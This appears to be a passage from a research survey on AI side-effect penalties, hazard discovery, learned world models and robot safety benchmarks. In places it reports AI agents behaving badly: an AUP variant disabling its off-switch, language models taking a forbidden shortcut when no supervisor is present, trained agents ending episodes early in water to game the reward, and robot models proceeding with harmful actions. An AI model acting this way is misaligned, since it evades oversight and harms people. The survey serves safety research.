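In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting performance. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but four or eight worked poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues. This apparent failure to transfer may reflect an unfair comparison, because the gridworld goals were all different and the SafeLife goals may not have been. Turner and colleagues varied the number of goals but kept the default encoder, which outputs a single number. By their description, every goal then rewards that same number, up to a change of scale, so the additional goals would have been separately trained estimates of one value. Repeating the test with an encoder that outputs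 several numbers would show whether variety still helps. A full account would also have to explain why extra copies made the agent worse.

### Results on new boards

For the main results, Turner and colleagues scored each agent on the same eight boards it had trained on, so an agent could do well by memorising which patterns to walk around. They used four sets of eight boards, and AUP's performance seemed to vary between sets. Four sets are too few to estimate that variation well, however many seeds are run on each.

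A separate experiment on append-still-easy gives some evidence about new boards. Turner and colleagues trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 boards, or on a new board in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of boards, but in every condition even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO. The last condition is the most informative because the agent cannot memorise the boards. In that condition, a version of AUP with a 16-number encoder reduced side effects considerably without losing reward. But this was a static task, and the one the researchers had used to tune their settings. They did not report the same test for append-spawn, where AUP's result was most impressive.

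Miret and colleagues did test on levels outside the training set, using a different method. They trained a separate safety agent whose only reward came from SafeLife's step-by-step signal of side effects. They then penalised the working agent when its action probabilities differed from the safety agent's. A safety agent trained on one task in a static world also helped on the other task in a moving world. The transferred agent matched one trained from scratch in the moving prune task but did somewhat worse in the moving append task.

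This is good evidence that learned caution can transfer from a static world to a moving one. But the safety agent had access to a harm signal, which AUP does not use. Miret and colleagues also selected the version of each agent that finished the test levels fastest, so the reported speeds are probably too favourable.

### When the penalty stops the agent

An agent can avoid a penalty on change by doing nothing, and in the 2019 gridworlds this happened whenever the penalty weight λ was above 1. That version of AUP divides the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals when the agent does nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more for any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The reward for reaching the goal is also 1, so the net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1.

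The SafeLife version does not divide the penalty in this way, so its λ has a different scale. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and when they raised it to 1 and then 5, the trained agent stopped moving entirely. They chose 0.1 on append-still-easy and kept it for the other three tasks, which the agent could still perform. The setting therefore transferred between tasks within SafeLife, but no one could have predicted its value from the gridworld results.

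In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does the task. This works only if there is a range of weights at which the agent does the task and causes few side effects. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, describes a SafeLife task with no such range. The agent had to remove patterns in a moving world, and penalty weights well below 0.35 made little difference to its performance or its side effects. Side effects fell to nearly zero only at weights above about 0.35, where performance also dropped quickly. Lowering the weight until the agent did the task would have produced an agent about as harmful as one with hardly any penalty.

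On pattern creation, every agent in the same report scored worse than one that did nothing. The score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that completed the whole task instantly would score 100, but side effects of 0.5 would reduce that to zero, the same score as doing nothing. Whether an agent beats inaction therefore depends partly on these weights, which are a judgement about how bad the damage is.

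### Harm that arrives later

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which can miss delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An AUP agent that looks ahead receives a penalty when it opens the door, but it has to open it to do its task. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

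The same thing would happen with the stove. If the robot turned on the dial a few steps ago, a fire is the default outcome in AUP's comparison, and the robot gains nothing by preventing it.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent should close the door. But this comparison also has a flaw, which appeared in the 2019 gridworlds. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

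Both comparisons also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver who lets go of the wheel is also doing nothing. A test of any such penalty should therefore include a delayed harm that the agent can still prevent and a situation where doing nothing is dangerous.

### Later versions of the idea

Some later methods keep AUP's comparison with inaction but change what they count. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse. In the 2019 tests, however, a version of AUP that penalised only decreases in what the agent could achieve disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve and so went unpenalised.

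*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with scores from smaller language models and adjusts λ after each action depending on whether the action caused a violation. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with about the same reward. The method needs feedback on every violation. A limited delay in that feedback only slows the adjustment, but a harm that nobody traces back to the agent would leave λ too low.

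*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark for language models that use software tools. It scores whether an agent completed its task separately from whether it made unauthorised changes. The requests are ordinary and harmless, so any damage is a side effect rather than the purpose of the task.

None of these experiments tests AUP in a world whose state is largely hidden. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the penalty to that case in theory. The agent has a belief *b* about the latent state before acting and a belief b′ afterwards, and the penalty is

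(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here *k* is the number of auxiliary measures, and E_b[uᵢ] is the expected value of measure *i* under belief *b*. Suppose the only measure is whether the stove is off, and the robot is 99% sure it is when its arm brushes the dial. If the robot's model gives a 30% chance that this turned the stove on, the robot's confidence that the stove is off falls to 69%, and the penalty is about 0.30.

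If the model contains no link between the arm and the dial, the belief does not change and the penalty is zero, even if the stove is now on. A penalty on beliefs can discourage only the changes that the agent's model includes as possible effects of its actions. Nayebi's results are proofs and do not show how well an agent could learn the model.

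## Testing when hazards must be discovered

Before a penalty like Nayebi's can work, the robot has to learn that knocking the dial may turn on the stove. The discovery switch in the eight-cell design represents this requirement. An agent can discover hazards in several ways, which differ in how much harm it does in the process.

### Four ways to learn of a hazard

A robot can learn that a stove is dangerous by touching it, hearing a person's warning, watching someone avoid it, or simulating contact in a learned model of the kitchen. The first three match standard categories in psychology: *Watch and Learn*, a review of how children learn about threats, separates direct experience, verbal instruction, and observation. It notes that most early learning about threats is second-hand. Another review, *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, notes that people can also come to fear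 events they have only imagined.

| Way of learning | What the agent needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering the harm | Enough accidents to learn from | Rare hazards |
| A warning | Someone who knows the hazard | Hazards nobody has thought of |
| Watching someone avoid it | Recordings of careful behaviour | The reason for the care |
| Imagining it | A model that predicts the harm, and someone or something to judge it | Harm unlike anything in the model's data |

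An experimenter should state which of these an agent is allowed to use, because an agent that learns quickly from its own accidents may be useless where the first accident is fatal.

### How long trial and error takes

Trial and error is quick when hazards are common. Han's larger world has six contexts and five actions, which makes 30 pairs, and six of those pairs are harmful. Suppose the contexts come up at random and the agent also picks its actions at random. It touches its first harmful pair after 30/6 = 5 trials on average and a second, different one after another 30/5 = 6. The last one alone takes 30. To touch all six, the agent needs on average

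30 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 73.5 trials

One trial in five does harm, so the agent does harm about 15 times if it learns nothing during the trials, and exactly six times if a single touch is enough for it to learn.

Han's agent should find the hazards even sooner. The harmful action gives the highest immediate reward, so an untrained agent will usually pick it the first time a context appears. It would then meet all six hazards in about 15 trials, the time it takes for every context to come up. The score of 0.74 more likely reflects the difficulty of working out, from 24 noisy numbers, which context each harm belongs to. Han attributes it instead to the difficulty of discovering sparse hazards.

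A hazard that turns up on average once in 1,000 episodes is much harder to find. The chance of missing it in 1,000 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the agent needs about 3,000 episodes to bring that down to 5%. If a house had ten independent hazards of this kind, a robot would miss an average of three or four of them in 1,000 episodes.

The same arithmetic limits what a test can establish. If an agent does no harm in *n* episodes, the highest harm rate *r* that is plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly r = 3/n. No harm in 300 episodes therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a hundred robots that each did 30 jobs a day would cause about 30 accidents a day. The bound also assumes that the test episodes resemble those in real use.

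Experimenters need far fewer episodes if they stage the hazard in every one, as in household-hazard tests for robots. If a robot does harm in 10% of staged encounters, and such encounters occur once in 1,000 ordinary episodes, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000. However, this method covers only the hazards that experimenters thought to stage, and they need other data to estimate how often real encounters occur.

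### Asking someone who knows

Trial and error also assumes that the agent can recover from its errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the case where it cannot. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Even at 99.9% per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is only 37%. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

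Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, they also give an algorithm that asks less and less often and ends up doing almost as well as the mentor, provided an agent could learn the mentor's behaviour if mistakes were recoverable.

The practical rule is for an agent to act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) counts a state as familiar if it is close to one the agent has already asked about. The paper also points out that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. For example, a robot that swings its arm just past a hot pan nine times records nine successes, even though each swing risked hitting the pan.

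Measuring how close two states are is easy on a board but unreliable from camera images. A hot stove may look just like the cold one the robot asked about yesterday, so the robot will not ask again.

### ReQueST: asking about imagined accidents

A robot could instead learn which situations are dangerous before it meets any, by showing a person hypothetical ones and getting feedback. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. The first tests used a simple 2D navigation task and a 2D car-racing game. A program gave the feedback in place of a person, and the world model used to generate the situations was learned from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe.

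Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, moved the method to a 3D arena that the agent sees in first person, as images of 96×72 pixels. The agent's task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe. The method has five steps:

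1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, or 160 person-hours in total, with instructions to stay safe.
2. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to predict future images from past images and actions. The network then served as a learned simulator.
3. The simulator produced clips of random behaviour. For 500 of them, a contractor drew a curve that rated each moment from −1 to 1, going up as the agent approached an apple and below zero near the edge. This took eight hours.
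4. A second network learned to predict the ratings. The researchers searched for imagined behaviour that this network rated especially high or low, and a contractor rated 200 of the resulting clips in two more hours. The high-rated clips reveal errors that an agent would exploit, and the low-rated ones show dangerous states that nobody has to visit.
5. Once in the arena, the agent imagined 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long. It chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 actions and planned again.

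A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true rewards and a penalty for falling, fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. However, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

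Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole process after deleting every recording that contained an unsafe state, and the trained agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid falling without an example of a fall because the recordings showed the edge and the contractor gave low ratings to being near it.

In a second version of the arena, the hazard was a way of cheating. The distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent kept its reward high by pushing the blocks as far apart as it could, and it barely did the task. ReQueST's agent, whose reward did not come from the blocks, was the only one that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid on the way to the apples.

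The original 2D system learned from simple labels such as "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", and this part of the method did not transfer to 3D. The 3D version with these labels barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. The drawn curves worked better because they gave feedback at every moment. A researcher who had tested only the original version in 3D might have concluded that the whole idea fails there.

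### What ReQueST assumes

Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise a dangerous state when they see it, or at least a wider set of states around it. Their method also relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, which a person can rate before any harm occurs. There are many such states near the edge of the arena, but almost none when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest training on plastic cups in the hope that the model generalises to porcelain ones.

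The short time scale is a further restriction. An episode of 900 steps lasts about 15 seconds, so each clip that the contractor rated covers less than one second, and the agent plans less than two seconds ahead. That is long enough to anticipate a fall, but too short to connect a knock on a stove's dial with a fire several minutes later. The network that predicts the ratings also takes only one image at a time as input, so aliasing limits it just as it limits Nath and colleagues' classifier.

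The human effort was manageable because exploring the arena takes no skill and many people can do it at once. Rahtz and colleagues cite helicopter flight as a task where only a few experts could provide safe recordings.

### Learned simulators in 2026

Several newer systems also let an agent practise or check its actions in a learned simulator, now usually called a world model. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on ReQueST, whose search for informative clips took more than three minutes of computing per 50-step clip. In the newer version, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately goes off the road. The person then compares 500 pairs of clips, first indicating whether each clip is safe. Training gives more weight to preferences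 based on safety than to those based on speed.

The agent never drove on the grass during training, whereas a standard algorithm spent about 50,000 steps there. But the agent's count of zero excludes the 600 recorded drives used to build the simulator, in which the researchers had deliberately included some unsafe driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that giving safety as a reason significantly reduced the time on grass once the agent was driving for real, but also somewhat reduced its performance. The agent coped when either the grass or the road changed colour, but did much worse when both changed. It had probably learned to treat green as dangerous and grey as safe, instead of learning to recognise the hazard itself.

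*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A video generator predicts what the camera would show after each action. One network estimates whether the robot in the generated video is completing its task, and another estimates the chance that it will hit an obstacle. The VLA then learns by trial and error in the generated video, with a penalty for collisions that increases when the predicted collision risk exceeds a set limit.

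The main measure is safe success, the share of trials in which a simulated robot arm finishes its task without touching an obstacle. All policies were trained only on Level I, where the obstacles are near the target object, while on Level II the obstacles are further away, in the robot's path. SafeVLA is the strongest comparison method and does not use a world model.

| Policy | Level I | Gain over start | Level II | Gain over start |
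|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.00% | – | 43.38% | – |
| SafeVLA | 45.00% | 6.00 | 49.50% | 6.12 |
| SafeDojo | 53.25% | 14.25 | 49.62% | 6.24 |

SafeDojo's advantage of more than eight points on Level I almost disappears on Level II. SafeVLA's gain was smaller, but none of it was lost when the obstacles moved. Practising in imagination therefore seems to have taught the robot much about the obstacles it trained with but little more about obstacles in general. *SafeDojo* also reports an average safe success rate of 70% over five tasks on a real robot arm. This was the best result among the methods compared, but the number of trials was modest.

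*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined outcomes to avoid hazards while the robot is working. Before each short sequence of movements, the robot's own video model predicts the outcome, and a small separate network estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot backs off and tries again. In new scenes of familiar simulated tasks, this cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. In 60 trials with staged hazards on a real robot, hazardous events fell from 43 to 6.

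### Where the imagined accidents come from

Both systems learned to predict accidents from records of accidents that robots had already had. SafeDojo's networks learned from 750 recorded collisions in each of four groups of simulated tasks. Shan and colleagues collected 7,392 risky examples, mostly in simulation, by deliberately spoiling expert movements, for example by loosening the grip so that an object slipped. This is a sensible and cheap way to collect accident data, but someone has to know which accidents to cause, and the simulator has to reproduce their consequences correctly.

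The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dataset can show a scene many times yet contain few outcomes of a particular action there. When a planner considers that action, the model has little data on which to base its prediction. If the recordings of a kitchen always show the stove switched off, a learned simulator may well predict that a hand can rest on it safely. Planning makes this problem worse because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to find those whose outcomes the model overestimates.

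ReQueST partly avoids this by having a person review the clips its model generates. The person can object to a hand on a stove even if the model predicts no burn. But the person can judge only what the clips show, so they cannot object to a fire that the model never generates.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a system that adds safety-critical objects to images of real scenes and uses a video generator to predict what a robot policy would do there. The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. The system can reveal unsafe behaviour without putting a robot or a person at risk, but someone still has to choose which hazards to add, so it does not discover them itself.

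### Language models in the gridworlds

Language models get hazard knowledge from a different source, the many warnings in their training text. Çağatan and Zhao tested how much this knowledge helps in the 2017 gridworlds. They gave each model the board as text, the last four steps and the list of possible actions, but not the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, called Instruct and Thinking. Newer and more capable models exist, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

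In Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, all four models, without any training on the level, scored between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the estimated maximum of about 45. This should not count as discovering the hazard, because the researchers found that the models correctly identified symbols on the board, such as L for lava. A model that recognises a symbol for a dangerous substance has in effect been warned. Repeating the test with arbitrary symbols would show how well the models find hazards whose symbols do not identify them.

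The lava level shows that knowing about a hazard is not enough to avoid it. The estimated maximum is about 40:

| Model | Island Navigation | Shifted lava |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |

In one run, GPT-5-mini moved up into the lava because it wrongly placed itself below the safe gap. In another, it went around the lava. The 2017 agents failed on this level after learning a route that no longer worked. The language models had never trained on the original layout, so the change in layout cannot explain their failure. They correctly identified lava as dangerous but got their own position wrong, which is a failure of perception.

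On the level with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption square for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the item up. It scored 41.3 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum. The score does not distinguish this mistake from a willingness to be switched off, and the researchers noticed it only because they read the model's reasoning.

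### When more training locks in the harm

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models (Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on four of the levels. Training worked well at every size on the lava level, where the reward accounts for the harm.

In the Absent Supervisor level, a shortcut leads through a square that the agent should not enter. The reward function penalises entering the square only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalises it. The models quickly found the shortcut and kept using it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the visible reward rose to about 40 and the hidden score to only about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it, and neither a longer history nor more precise credit for individual steps helped.

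Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure to explore. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a good route at once, so they settle on it before they find the safe one. That is plausible for episodes with a supervisor, where the longer, safe route earns more, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more, so a model that found the safe route would have no reason to prefer it. More exploration also cannot reveal a harm that does not affect anything the agent observes.

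Training failed in a different way in Island Navigation, where most of the trained models learned to head for the water. Reaching the water ends the episode, just as reaching the goal does, and a short episode avoids the penalty for many further steps. The agents met the hazard often enough to learn from it, but the training algorithm compares attempts with one another, and drowning early scored better than wandering for a long time. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but its other runs did not do so reliably.

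### Working out hidden side effects

An agent can also infer a hazard from its delayed consequences and then run an experiment to check. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for office work. The system, E-Ledger, is a harness, meaning the software around a language model that controls what the model sees and does. It operates company databases under written policies. In the paper's example, assigning equipment to an employee also changes the equipment's priority, but the database's reply omits this change. A later transfer of the same equipment then breaks a policy, although it looks harmless.

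E-Ledger checks every proposed action against the policies, which the researchers have turned into code. It also keeps a list of hidden side effects, which is empty at first. A second system, WorldAbduct, fills the list by searching records of earlier tasks for facts that changed without an explanation. It guesses which earlier action caused the change, tests the guess with chosen actions in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the resulting rule to the list only if it passes.

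In one case, the agent suspected that the system automatically increased costs above $10,000. It tried amounts below that threshold, saw that they changed too, and found that the increase happened whenever someone created a record. Of 64 such guesses, 50 passed directly, eight passed after revision and six remained unresolved. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 rules on the final lists with the environment's actual rules and found that 49 were fully correct. The other five had the right effect but an incomplete description of when it applies.

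They then removed the list from the finished system and ran it again with the language model GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Version | Safe completion | Task completion | No policy violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Without the learned rules | 40% | 55% | 85% |

Safe completion means finishing the task, or correctly refusing an impossible one, without breaking a policy. The fall from 75% to 40% is large, but it amounts to only seven of the 20 test tasks. Most of it came from unfinished work, while the number of tasks with a policy violation rose from one to three. The code that checks each action was still running and probably prevented more violations. The ablation is therefore good evidence that knowing the side effects helps an agent finish its work within the rules, but only weak evidence that this knowledge prevents harm.

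The test tasks were new variants of the ten types the system had learned from, so the rules transferred to new tasks in the same world. Gao and colleagues had to run the learning process again in each of two simulated science environments.

The written policies defined harm for the agent in advance, so it had to discover only which actions cause it. The agent could also experiment freely, because a mistake in a fresh copy of a database hurts nobody. A household robot has no disposable copy of the kitchen in which to test the dial, so it would have to experiment in a learned simulator, whose predictions about the dial are only as good as the recordings it was trained on.

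## Measuring harm in robot policies separately from task success

Simulated kitchens also let researchers count the harm a robot's control policy does. Most robot benchmarks count only completed tasks, but several from 2026 also measure harm, much as HASARD reports cost alongside reward in Doom. They score a policy only on its movements, not on what happens inside the network.

### How a vision-language-action model acts

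Developers build a VLA by taking a network that already handles images and text and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The VLA often receives the arm's current position along with the camera images and the instruction. Some VLAs output movement commands as a series of discrete symbols, much as a language model produces words. Others, including the widely used π0 and π0.5, output a chunk, a short sequence of continuous movements. At 20 control steps per second, a chunk of ten steps lasts half a second. If the robot completes the chunk before processing another image, it cannot react to changes during that time.

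Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Jump In* that imitating such recordings never teaches a VLA to decline a command it can carry out. A VLA outputs only movements, so it can't object in words, and the closest it can come to refusing is to stay still.

### Safety rules for a whole movement

The usual score records only whether the robot reached the goal before time ran out. A robot that slams a bottle into a shelf and then puts it in the right place still counts as successful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks and success scores of two benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), and also checks the recorded movements against safety rules.

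They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. For example, this rule limits contact force:

G[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N)

G means "always", so the force F must stay below 200 newtons from the start of the episode to its end at time T. The robustness ρ of the rule is the smallest margin at any step:

ρ = minₜ (200 − F(t))

A negative ρ means that the robot broke the rule. Suppose the simulator records these forces while a robot puts a bottle on a shelf:

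| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 0 | 40 | 260 | 90 | 30 |
| Margin (N) | 200 | 160 | −60 | 110 | 170 |

The robustness is −60, so the run is unsafe even though the force was within the limit at four of the five steps. To measure severity, Fan and colleagues divide the size of the violation by the distance between the limit and a level they treat as severe, and cap the result at 1. The severe level for force is 400 N, so the severity is 60/200 = 0.3. A contact of 201 N would score 0.005 and one of 500 N would score 1.

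If the robot also pushed a nearby glass by 8 mm, it would break a second rule, which has a limit of 5 mm and a severe level of 10 mm. That violation would have a severity of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. The run would receive the higher of the two scores, 0.6. The Violation Severity Index is the average score over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero.

The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all runs in which the robot completes the task and breaks a rule. Dividing it by the success rate gives the share of successes that were unsafe.

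The eight families of rules also cover tilting or dropping a held object, straining a joint and hitting the robot's own arm. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it about 60°, so the 15° tilt limit does not apply to that task.

### High success with frequent violations

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on the tabletop tasks and nine in the kitchens. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. Among five kitchen policies that faced the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

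These rates depend heavily on the limits. The 200 N limit comes from a standard for robots that work beside people, and the simulated scenes contain no people. On average, 45.9% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe at that limit, compared with 25.5% at 500 N and 71.1% at 100 N. The policies' rankings mostly held under moderate changes to the limits, but at 500 N the safest policy lost its clear lead in all five groups of tasks. No policy broke the joint-torque rule, so it did not affect the comparison.

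The simulated forces are also imprecise, and many violations last only one step. Fan and colleagues therefore rescored the runs, counting excessive force only if it lasted at least two steps (a tenth of a second). By this count, the fifteen tabletop policies were still unsafe in 10–22% of episodes, and 26–46% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe. In a small test on a real arm, four of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

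Some violations may reflect the task more than the policy. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. The task may require forceful contact, or the rule may be too strict for it.

Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Over three seeds, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success scores alone could not have guided this training, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

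### Counting every violation as a failure

*LIBERO-Safety*, published in June 2026, combines safety and success in one score. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. The benchmark has 75 tasks in five suites, each with three levels of difficulty. Four suites test physical safety, and the fifth tests whether a model rejects dangerous instructions.

The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which left out the hardest level and the whole fifth suite. The policy with the best overall result was π0.5:

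| Suite | Level 0 success | Level 1 success | Level 2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Working with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand holding an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

A policy can score low here without often causing harm. On the hardest level with a hand in the way, 51.3% of runs succeeded and 10.0% ended in a collision, so nearly 39% failed without a collision. The robot often hesitated until time ran out, got its arm stuck or picked up the wrong object.

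Harm can also increase while the success rate barely changes. When the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, success fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but the collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. Because an episode ends at the first violation, the results cannot show how often the robot would have finished the task if it had continued.

For the fifth suite, the researchers showed a still image and an instruction to two models that reason about robot tasks. Neither model controlled the arm in this test, so even a good result would not show that a model stops while controlling a robot. One of them, RoboBrain2.0, rejected 80% of the openly malicious instructions but only 20% of the most subtly dangerous ones.

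### Stopping when only the scene shows the danger

Chang and colleagues built 91 scenes for their November 2026 benchmark in which carrying out the instruction always causes harm, such as closing a microwave when a cat is in the way of the door. The only safe response is to stop. The benchmark covers fire, burns, collisions, electricity, poisoning and property damage. In 34 scenes the original instruction is an ordinary request and only the image shows the danger. In 30 the wording hints at the danger, and in 27 the wording states it. Twelve control scenes involve similar actions with nothing at risk.

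A program checks the simulator after every step for a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Nothing in the simulator can burn or break, so the benchmark measures whether the robot creates the danger but not how bad the result would be.

Chang and colleagues tested eight VLAs and twelve general-purpose vision-language models. The general-purpose models controlled the arm with commands such as "pick" and "place" and could also refuse. In a separate test, these models saw the same images and instructions and only had to say whether following the instruction would be risky. Some of the results were:

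| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused | Failed | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 (a VLA) | – | 0% | 81.0% | 19.0% |

These models gave similar answers when asked about the risk, but their harm rates ranged from 2.9% to 69.6%, so asking models about risk is a poor substitute for a closed-loop test. Across all twelve general-purpose models, the harm rate was 49.7% when only the image showed the danger, 34.4% when the wording hinted at it and 25.2% when the wording stated it.

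In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the model's written notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The model wrote each note after choosing its actions, so an omission does not prove that it failed to detect the danger. In another 16.3% of these episodes, the model identified a danger and went ahead anyway. GPT-6 Astra, for example, planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it with the microwave door.

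The main prompt did not mention safety. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, the harm rate fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Better prompts may therefore prevent some of this harm, but most of it remained even with the reminder.

### Sliding along walls

The designers of a simulator must also decide what happens when a robot drives into a wall. They can let it keep moving along the wall (a sliding rule) or make it stay where it is (a blocking rule). In *Successful but Unsafe* (October 2026), Pham, Luong and Le compared the two rules using a benchmark called VLN-SAFE. They ran six published agents on the same 1,839 indoor routes, each described by an instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left", and counted a contact whenever the simulator cut a forward step short.

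| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

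OmniNav is the most successful agent under sliding but only the third under blocking. Sliding is the common choice, but only three of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed stated which rule they used. A reader who sees only the success rate under sliding cannot tell how much of it depends on scraping along walls.

The average share of steps with a collision rose from 4.0–8.0% under sliding to 13.9–62.4% under blocking, depending on the agent. Most agents still look safer under blocking in the last two columns, because many runs with contact now ended in failure and so were not counted as successes. Harm among successes should therefore always appear beside harm over all runs.

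Measured harm also depends on how researchers detect contact. Some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move. A robot sliding along an obstacle still moves, so this method missed contact in 78–88% of the episodes where it occurred.

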